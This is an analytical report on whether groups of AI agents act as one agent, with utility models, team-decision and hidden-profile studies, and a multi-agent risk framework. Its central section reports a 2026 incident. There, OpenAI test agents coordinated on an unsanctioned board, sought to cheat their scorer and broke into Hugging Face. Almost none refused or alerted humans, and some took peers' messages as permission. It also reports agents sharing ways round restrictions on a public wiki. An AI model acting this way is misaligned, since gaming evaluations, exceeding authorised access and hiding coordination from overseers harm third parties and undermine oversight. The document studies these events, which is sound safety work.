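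At the original cost of 3, w is above the threshold of 1/2. Maintaining the server raises an agent's utility by 0.2, so all three do it. A single agent that controlled all three and maximised their total payoff would do the same, because each agent that maintains the server adds 3 to the total.

If the cost rises to 4, the threshold rises to 3/4. Maintaining would then lower an agent's utility by 0.4, so all three stop. An agent maximising the total payoff would continue, because each act of maintenance still adds 2 to the total. This one intervention therefore shows that the group does not maximise its total payoff.

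The modeller can try another utility function, such as one that multiplies costs by 1.8. A maximiser of this function gets 6 - 5.4 = 0.6 from each act of maintenance at a cost of 3, and 6 - 7.2 = -1.2 at a cost of 4, so it maintains in the first case and stops in the second, like the real agents. It matches them at every cost, since both stop maintaining once the cost passes 3⅓.

However, it fails when someone changes who benefits. If the cost stays at 3 but the whole benefit of 6 goes to the other two agents, 3 each, the maintainer loses 3 while the group's mean still rises by 1. The maintainer's utility then changes by 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6, so it stops. A single maximiser would act as before, because the cost and the total benefit are the same.

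| Situation | Real agents, w = 0.6 | Maximiser of the total | Maximiser that counts costs 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 3, benefit of 2 to each agent | maintain (0.2) | maintains (3) | maintains (0.6) |
| Cost 4, benefit of 2 to each agent | skip (-0.4) | maintains (2) | skips (-1.2) |
| Cost 3, benefit of 3 to each of the others | skip (-0.6) | maintains (3) | maintains (0.6) |

The numbers in brackets are the changes in each decision-maker's utility from one act of maintenance.

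A third utility function fits all three rows. For each act of maintenance, it counts the maintainer's own benefit three times, the others' benefit once and the cost three times. The scores are 6 + 4 - 9 = 1, 6 + 4 - 12 = -2 and 0 + 6 - 9 = -3, which have the right signs. They are also five times the changes in the real agents' utility, because the function is the agents' own formula in another form. The function works because the effect of each agent's maintenance doesn't depend on what the others do, unlike the effect of a choice in a game like Hi-Lo.

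This single agent has odd values, since it cares about a benefit three times as much when the benefit goes to whoever did the work. The one-agent model also needs adjusting if someone changes one of the members. For example, if a developer sets A's w to 0, A stops doing maintenance that costs 3 while B and C continue, so the model needs a separate rule for A's work. With that rule added, it is no simpler than a model of three agents.

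Whether these agents count as one therefore depends on which interventions and utility functions the modeller allows. It makes sense to choose both before running the test, based on what one needs to predict. A firm that expects only the cost of maintenance to change can safely use the maximiser that counts costs 1.8 times. If it also plans to change which agents benefit, it should model all three agents.

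## What did large groups of AI agents do in the incidents of 2026?

A modeller can write down the payoffs of the three agents on the test server. But in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents with separate tasks formed a group that OpenAI had not intended. A modeller has to infer these agents' goals from what they wrote and did.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Its authors work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI didn't pay them, but it set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

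### Separate tasks, many of them impossible

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them enough computing power to run for days. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

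On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that all the agents used. Others found it and replied, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, breaking the rules of their tasks and entering the company's systems without permission.

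Most of the attackers wanted to know how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of opening the board, the agents had found a way to get the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail those that had cheated. They hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Any model of the agents' behaviour therefore has to use the payoffs they expected, because the actual payoffs gave them no reason to attack.

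### The coordinator and the group's rules

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began giving work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had at some point received work from the new agent, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

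The coordinator had less control than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss". Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5 per cent by 11 July. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest once its own line of enquiry there failed. Orders were also a small share of the messages. An automatic sort found about 63,400 messages that shared information, asked questions or reported results, and about 3,800 that claimed work, proposed plans or called for a pause. The sort relied on patterns in the wording, so it probably missed some orders, but the difference is large.

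The agents developed rules for the things they shared. An agent could own a file or a project, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared from a shared store and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file, because only the owner had the right to do so. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and put the file back when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

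The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry. One agent posted a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent, even though they may not have had time to object.

Some conventions spread without an order from a coordinator. On 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox so that it would not lose replies, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Others copied it, and agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

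### Conflicts, impersonation and refusals

Agents also interfered with each other's work. One found that someone had changed a file despite its hold, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and planned to reverse the change and post a veto. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another agent had ignored requests to pause and that its programs were blocking a shared queue.

Names on the board were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

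Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. A few refused altogether and called the activity unethical or malicious. One other agent avoided anything that would shut down Hugging Face's computers, but went on using the stolen access.

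One veto worked as intended. An agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objecting agent had the same name as the one that first found working credentials for Hugging Face, so it was apparently willing to break into the company but not to mislead one of its users.

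Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. Some agents instead posted their concerns on the message board, as if it had the authority to deal with them.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's research needed a volunteer because the experiment might end that agent's run or make its own task impossible, though the results would help the others. On 9 July, an agent with little computing budget left agreed to try something that might crash its system beyond recovery. It announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents began warning everyone not to repeat it.

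Other volunteers arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. One of them described this as altruistic, because it would never see the result. The agent that first proposed the idea prepared to do the same, but withdrew minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task was too great.

The coordinator later appointed recruiters and told them to look for agents near the end of their budgets. Recruiters also approached agents that called themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen their flag by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them. One such agent had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The hesitant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing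 away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead. It appears to have decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that each agent wanted to pass its own task, and a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. This explains the attack well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours.

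Self-interest can also explain much of the sharing. On the test server, an agent with no concern for others would maintain the server if it gave up less than the 2 it gets back. Posting a message takes almost no effort, and another agent may turn it into a cheat that the sender can use. Self-interest could even explain why the founder gave away its notes, because it was still running that afternoon and could have benefited from its successor's work.

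But self-interested agents should leave burdensome work to others, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any such free-riding. Trade doesn't explain why the agents did this work, since the researchers found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. Self-interest also doesn't explain why an agent would send information that could only arrive after its own run had ended.

Another possibility is that agents gave some weight to their peers' success. Suppose a volunteer still has a chance s of passing its own task, and the experiment would destroy that chance but raise every other agent's by 1 percentage point. In a large group, the change in the volunteer's utility is close to

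0.01 × w - (1 - w) × s

where w is its group weight. An agent with w = 0.5 volunteers only if its own chance is below 1 per cent, and an agent with w = 0.9 only if its chance is below about 9 per cent. Even agents that care a good deal about the group should therefore volunteer only when they have little to lose.

If the agents reasoned as a team, they would compare plans for the whole group. In a group of 1,200, the same experiment produces about 12 extra passes, which outweighs any one agent's chance of passing. The best plan uses the agent with the least to lose, but an agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing should also agree if no volunteer with less to lose is available.

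The fourth explanation is that agents treated messages from one another as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it now had permission. Wijk and colleagues quote a volunteer that wrote, "We should obey collective."

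Each explanation gives a reason for the recruiters' choice of agents with little left to lose.

| Explanation | Why recruiters choose agents with little to lose | What an agent with a good chance of passing does |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | these agents give up nothing, and the recruiter may gain a cheat | refuses |
| Weight on peers | they need the least persuading | refuses, unless its group weight is very high |
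| Team reasoning | their loss costs the team least | accepts if the plan needs it |
| Messages as instructions | the coordinator told the recruiters to | accepts if told to |

So the recruiters' choice doesn't support any of the four over the others. Much of the pattern may even come from the coordinator alone, because the recruiters were following its directions about whom to look for.

Cases of agents with good prospects would be more useful, but there are few of them. The agent that proposed reporting on the scorer thought it would probably pass, and it withdrew. This fits self-interest or a modest group weight better than team reasoning, though the agent also thought its experiment would add little. Another agent agreed to a sacrifice while it still had a very large budget. But it was already poisoned and reasoned that its own utility might be close to zero, so its agreement fits any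 explanation that allows for some concern or obedience.

The agents' language is weak evidence for team reasoning. They often wrote "we", but these models also use "we" when working alone. OpenAI quotes an agent that wrote, "We just need solve", when it had copied a hidden program during training, with no team involved. The deliberate division of labour is better evidence. The coordinator complained of duplicated effort, and many agents took on part of an existing project without working out whether it would help their own task. But an agent that was following instructions, or that assumed the project would help its own task, could do the same.

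The evidence for obedience is mixed too. Agents bargained, delayed and refused, which they wouldn't do if every message worked as a command. Recruiters also gave reasons based on scores and fairness. This suggests they expected volunteers to weigh the consequences, though it doesn't show that the volunteers did.

Some agents may have copied the others. One agent accepted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". None of the four explanations fully covers this, because an agent can treat other agents' behaviour as a sign that something is acceptable without caring about them, planning with them or obeying them.

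Self-interest explains most of the reasons for joining and much of the sharing. The sacrifices need a further explanation, such as a modest concern for peers or a habit of obedience. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could send agents the same request while varying each agent's chance of passing and the number of others it would help. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

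After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. It reported that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. An agent's willingness to break the rules therefore depends heavily on its context, but the test didn't measure its willingness to help other agents.

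### Training, copies and AI analysts

The main model in the incident was an internal research model. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. In some training tasks, a model could start a few subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI found that agents sometimes collaborated through improvised channels even without this tool, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

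OpenAI believes that the habit began as a generalisation from training with the official tool. That is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate it. If OpenAI is right, that would also somewhat support the instruction explanation, because a subagent normally receives its task in a message from another agent. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should reduce the sacrifices if obedience caused them, but agents might continue to volunteer if the cause was concern for peers.

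Training agents to work together is common. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls collaboration between agents an industry trend and says he was "not so surprised" by the incident. His company hosts spaces where people can add their own agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol. When hundreds of copies of one model find the same board and join the same attack, they may be reacting alike instead of deciding together. Wijk and colleagues suggest that sharing a model may also explain how agents immediately understood very terse messages.

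The two models may have behaved differently. A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the rounded figures for the attack, these counts suggest that about 60 per cent of the internal model's agents joined, compared with about 30 per cent of Sol's. The comparison is rough, and the two sets of agents may have started at different times or had different budgets.

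The investigators also relied on AI for much of their analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they had no time to check its labels for the 100 agents' motives in detail. The number of messages is much more reliable than any count of motives. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and found the likely writer of 99 among their transcripts, so they probably saw most of what happened on the board.

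### The group on the public wiki

A group of agents left about 18,000 posts on public websites between May and early July 2026. Most were on an old German-language wiki that people had almost stopped using. The researchers who run collusion.wiki collected the posts and believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

These agents had to look up facts on the web to answer a series of questions, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, then as little as about a minute for each of the others. OpenAI had apparently allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to exchange answers, find out what would come next and share ways round their restrictions. They started posting links there on 24 May, began coordinating on a large scale on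 16 June, and made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days.

collusion.wiki gives good but indirect evidence that these were OpenAI's agents. Many chose names that included "OpenAI", and 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from OpenAI's own addresses began on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. They used over 3,700 names, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were, or whether they were in training or under test.

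The agents that posted on the wiki had tasks with answers, unlike many of the tasks in ExploitGym. Impossible tasks may explain why the July group went to such lengths, but they can't be the only reason that agents start to collaborate. The wiki agents' motives are less clear from their posts. Sharing an answer takes little effort, and an agent that posts one can hope to find others it needs. The agents' chains of thought might show whether they acted out of self-interest or generosity, but these are not public.

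### Was either group a collective agent?

Several writers treat the July group as more than a collection of agents. Forward Future's *OpenAI accidentally created a machine institution* describes it as an organisation with a shared memory and enough continuity to survive the loss of its members. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* argues that if the group is the unit of analysis, messages between agents look more like one mind's notes to itself than like conversation. OpenAI's technical report calls the group an "agent collective".

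The group's behaviour gives this view some support, because it did three things that a single agent with 1,200 workers might also have done. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects within hours when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising. After one volunteer failed to return, others warned against repeating its experiment. The group also gave its riskiest work to members with little to lose.

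However, the agents also overwrote each other's files, ignored holds and disagreed about what was acceptable. OpenAI described the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Imperfect coordination doesn't rule out group agency, since people in companies also quarrel and duplicate work. But by Pettit's criteria, the July group lacked a recognised voice that could settle what it wanted. The small team that replaced the missing file came closer to meeting those criteria, because it had an owner, a precedent and a procedure for raising objections.

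It is also unclear what the group's goal would be. OpenAI's technical report says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". If the goal was to get into Hugging Face, the group succeeded. But Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted a general way to deceive the scorer, and that the agents had not achieved this by 13 July. An observer who can choose the goal afterwards can therefore make the group look successful or unsuccessful.

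The formal test for a collective agent relies on interventions, and two events in July resembled them. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, which erased an earlier message board. Agents in new runs created another within about two days. OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier board existed, so each new copy may already have had the habit of making boards, even though the result looks like a group recovering from an attack. Consistent with this, agents in the new runs started two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the one that became popular didn't know about the other.

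The second event came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have caused this, but the group had also lost many ordinary members and found little of use at Hugging Face. Neither event clearly shows whether the group depended on its coordinators.

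The evidence suggests that the July group as a whole was more like a loose organisation of similar agents, with overlapping goals and some well-coordinated teams, than a single agent. A one-agent model would have predicted the general direction of their work, but not the refusals, the conflicts or the rival message boards. The wiki group, which collusion.wiki calls a "swarm" too, is harder to judge, because agents that exchange answers for their own benefit could have produced many of the same posts.

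The name "swarm" could still matter if it affects how the agents behave. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that people should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm, because a model's view of itself matters. It leaves open whether ideas from economics, sociology or the study of swarms will describe such groups best.

Redwood Research argues that this kind of coordination could be dangerous even if the models mostly pursue short-term aims, because agents could leave behind either a lasting foothold in a company's systems or ideas that spread to later models. Something similar had already happened on 19 July, when agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a service. The later agents could benefit from this work without belonging to the same collective agent.

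## Where does treating a group as one agent mislead?

The agents in the July attack had separate tasks, and nobody had designed them as a team. But the one-agent model can mislead even when all the members want exactly the same thing, because each may know something the others don't.

### One goal, divided information

Team decision theory, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, deals with groups of this kind. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines a team as a set of agents that share one utility function and have no private goals. In this model, each agent remembers its own observations and the messages it receives, and acts on both. Sending a message may reduce the team's utility.

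Suppose agents A and B care only about their joint payoff. Restarting the test server gains them 6 if both can pause their work, but loses them 10 if either can't. Each can pause half the time, independently of the other, and knows only about its own work. Either agent can restart the server. If A restarts it whenever A can pause, B will be unable to pause half the time, so the expected payoff of each restart is 0.5 × 6 - 0.5 × 10 = -2. If the agents can't communicate, their best plan is never to restart the server, which gives them 0. A single agent that knew about both jobs would restart it only when both could pause, which happens a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1.5.

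B can close the gap by telling A whenever B can pause, because A needs no other information. B would send this message half the time, so the plan is worthwhile if each message lowers the payoff by less than 3. The developer could also change the server so that it restarts only when both agents press a button. Each agent would press it whenever it could pause, and they would get the full 1.5 without any messages.

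Finding the best plan for a team gets much harder as the problem grows. Pynadath and Tambe prove that if the team can't communicate, the problem is NEXP-complete. It is then as hard as any problem whose solution may take exponentially long to write out and check, so no method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. If communication is free, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Such problems can still take extremely long, but most computer scientists expect them to be easier than NEXP-complete ones.

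Planning for a team is easier when the agents can communicate freely, because they can tell each other everything they see. The team then faces the same problem as one agent with all their observations, which can consider each possible observation separately and choose the best response to it. Without messages, agent A's best response to what it sees depends on what agent B would do in every situation B might be in, and vice versa. A planner therefore has to compare complete plans for both agents.

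In this theory, a team with a common goal and free, instant, reliable messages can do as well as a single agent. The complexity results concern finding the best possible plan in the hardest cases, so a good plan may be much easier to find. When sending messages has a downside, a team shouldn't send every one. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a teamwork system designed to weigh that downside, still tended to communicate more than necessary in many settings.

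### What teams leave unsaid

Even when agents can send as many messages as they like, they have to work out what is worth mentioning. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every member knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts spread among its members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups discussed facts that all members knew substantially more than facts that only one member knew, and solved these tasks less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

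Li, Naito and Shirado gave such tasks to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts favour the hill, which has a driveway as well as trails. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

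Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The table gives three of the results.

| | Members before discussion | Members after discussion | Individuals with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
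| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually got right when they had all the facts and wrong when the facts were divided among them. This selection guarantees a gap before discussion but doesn't prevent discussion from closing it.

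The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent when the researchers made every agent disclose everything in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Longer discussions helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3 per cent at 20. A prompt to share all information raised its accuracy to only 46.7 per cent.

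The agents did better when each shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds of this, they summed up the evidence and voted, and GPT-4.1 got 80 per cent of the 18 tasks right. Simply telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6.

Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion added 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but only 0.6 in groups of seven. The size of this effect is uncertain because the groups of five, six and seven had just five tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

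### Finding the relevant facts

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built more realistic problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that settle the answer only when all are present. They compared three conditions. In the first, one model received all the facts. In the second, each team member received one fact, and a coordinator chose who should speak and made the decision. In the third, each member of the same team instead received documents containing its fact and had to find the fact in them.

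Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among the members, and another 19.9 points lower when members had to find them. All members had the same payoff, so conflicting interests can't explain either drop. The test included only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which probably raises the single agent's score, at least for GPT-5.5.

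Training can improve how a team communicates without making its decisions much better. Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and team members on contract problems, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. The share of cases in which the coordinator questioned every member rose from 80.6 to 100 per cent, and the score rose from 12.0 to 22.4 per cent. On a different set of contract problems, the coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent. These figures come from a single training run.

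*Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) analyses truthful agents that share a goal but can each perceive only some dimensions of the task. If part of the goal depends on a dimension that none of them can perceive, the team may achieve it by accident, but no member can confirm this. For example, three agents that can't measure a server's energy use might reduce it without knowing. An observer who modelled them as one agent trying to reduce energy use would expect them to stop once they had succeeded. The argument is purely mathematical, and the preprint doesn't test it on working agents.

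### When restraint has a price

Agents may also pursue a common goal only while each gives up little by doing so. On the test server, the full coalition shrank to a pair because each agent did better by leaving. A resource that can run out makes the problem worse, because what the agents take now reduces what they can use later.

Suppose A, B and C share 90 computing credits, and whatever they leave at the end of the day doubles overnight, up to a maximum of 90. If each takes 15 a day, they leave 45, and the pool refills every night. If each takes 20, they leave 30, which becomes 60, and they use it all on the second day. Each gets 40 in total. If A alone cuts back to 15, the pool lasts until the third day, when 30 credits remain. If they divide these equally, B and C end up with 50 each, but A still gets 40. A gains nothing by taking less unless the others do too.

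GovSim, a benchmark from 2024, tested earlier language models on similar problems involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, even though they could have used it sustainably. The models had neutral instructions, so the result shows what they did by default, not what they would do if a principal asked them to conserve the resource.

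Asking agents to limit their use of a shared resource may not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may weigh short-term gains against sustainability differently from their principals, and may take more when they see others doing so. An organisation whose agents hold back can also lose out to one whose agents don't. The framework therefore recommends quotas or prices that apply to everyone, and automatic limits when total use gets too high.

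Evidence from 2026 on free-riding is mixed. In Zeng and Rudzicz's version of Cleanup, players outside an alliance largely stopped cleaning the river, but the investigators of the July incident noticed no free-riding on the message board, where posting took almost no effort. A group may therefore look like a single agent when its members give up little by cooperating, and stop looking like one when they have to give up a lot. Someone who has seen A, B and C only when they had plenty of credits has no data on what they do when credits are scarce.

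### Agents with different overseers

If one firm runs A, B and C, it can impose a quota on all three. If they have different principals, there may be nobody who can do this. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can change or stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | a firm's internal coding agents | that organisation |
| Several organisations accept common rules | buying and selling agents in an online marketplace | each organisation for its own agents; the marketplace can enforce its rules |
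| Agents meet without common rules | a service agent that answers unknown agents on the web | each organisation for its own agents only |

Modelling a group as one agent suggests that someone could change the group's goal or shut the group down. Under the second and third arrangements, no single organisation has that power over all the members. The model might still predict how the agents behave if left alone, but it would be misleading about how anyone could intervene.

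Reid and colleagues describe a buying agent whose principal authorises it to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit. If the buying and selling agents worked for the same firm, the firm could cancel the deal. But the seller is a different organisation, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

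A firm may run every agent in its customer-service system until a customer sends an agent to make an enquiry, and the firm may not notice the change. The two sides may then use the same words with different meanings. A form with a field labelled "deadline" doesn't help if one agent enters the dispatch date and the other reads it as the delivery date.

Much of the framework is analysis rather than measurement. Few of the businesses consulted for it were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems, and most outward-facing agents had narrow tasks. It is therefore better evidence of who could respond to a failure between organisations than of how often such failures occur.

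### When the members change

Groups of agents can change quickly. Suppose that each day, a developer has a 5 per cent chance of replacing each of three agents. After two weeks, the chance that all three original agents remain is 0.95 to the power of 42, or about 12 per cent. If they had promised to maintain the server and kept no record of the promise, at least one of the agents that made it would probably be gone.

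A company can keep a promise after its staff have changed because its records and procedures survive. A group of agents can do something similar if new members read and follow a shared record. Otherwise, an outsider who relies on the group's promise is relying on particular agents that may soon be gone. The usual deterrents to breaking a promise are also weak. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't apply to agents with short-lived identities, and that an agent with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name.

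Records can also preserve mistakes. One agent may write something false in a shared file, and others may build on it as if it were true. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. The agents came to accept a single fabrication as fact and defended it against correction.

When a group's behaviour continues after its members change, the new agents may be following the group's records, or they may behave like the old ones because they run the same model, as the agents that rebuilt the July message board may have done. A developer could test these explanations by giving some new members the records but a different model, and others the same model but no records. Test results for a group can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the group's members and the connections between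 them may change after the test.

### Finding out who decided

Suppose a contractor asks a firm's assistant to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent in plain text but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

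When a group of agents books the wrong flight, saying that "the system" did it is accurate but doesn't identify what to fix. The assistant left out details, the booking agent guessed instead of asking, and the developer let the agents pass on requests as free text. Reid and colleagues, who use this example, suggest a form with required fields, so that the booking agent would notice the gaps and ask. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

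A developer with complete records can sometimes find the source of a failure by changing one part of a conversation. Park and colleagues did this with teams working on 44 tax problems. Some team members had relevant facts, while others had only documents that contained none of them. The teams succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the messages from members without relevant facts, left everything else unchanged, and had the decision-maker choose again, success rose to 68.9 per cent.

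When those members had no documents to read, removing their messages made no significant difference. So the messages they wrote after reading irrelevant documents had misled the decision-maker, though the experiment doesn't show whether the length or the content of the messages was the cause. The overall score would have shown only that the team was doing badly.

Finding the source is harder when the agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation keeps its own records. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. A signature would commit the organisation to its account, but it wouldn't prove the account was true. Someone would also need a way to trace each agent to the principal responsible for it.

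Even with a complete record, it may be unclear who is responsible. Some failures result from a combination of reasonable actions, so no single agent made the decisive mistake. In other groups, one identifiable agent makes each decision, but which agent that is keeps changing, as under the random-dictator rule. Reid and colleagues hold that someone should be answerable for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on what it can do. By that standard, the firm in the travel example can't blame only the booking agent, because the firm decided how the agents exchange requests.

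### The opposite error

Testing each agent separately to avoid these mistakes can also mislead, because a group may develop goals or abilities that its members lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, calls this emergent agency and counts it among its risk factors.

On the hidden-profile tasks, for example, GPT-4.1's agents were right 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion and 23.3 per cent afterwards. An evaluator who treated the group as one agent with all the facts would expect a score of 73.3 per cent, which is far too high. Testing the agents one at a time would lead the evaluator to conclude that the group could hardly do the tasks at all.

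Some of a team's ability comes from members building on what others have said. Park and colleagues took conversations between agents running Qwen3, an open model, and added correct inferences that mostly combined facts from different members. Adding these inferences raised the success rate by 14.6 percentage points for the smaller version of Qwen3 and 17.7 for the larger one when Qwen3 also made the final decision. Members can also build on each other's mistakes. Removing statements that relied on an earlier error raised the larger version's success rate by 5.7 points.

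A group may even carry out a plan that no member could have proposed at the start. In Amornbunchornvej's example, two agents have to move an object from the point (0, 0) to (1, 0). The first perceives only the object's horizontal position and can move it only along a slope that rises at 20 degrees. The second perceives only the object's height and can move it only downwards. At first the second agent sees nothing to do, because the height is already correct. The first agent then moves the object to about (1, 0.36), which makes the height wrong, and the second brings it down to (1, 0). Combining the plans that each agent could make at the start would have missed this one.

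Testing agents separately also does not show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions when tested alone, and the group answers by majority vote. The majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if the agents' errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they are always wrong about the same questions.

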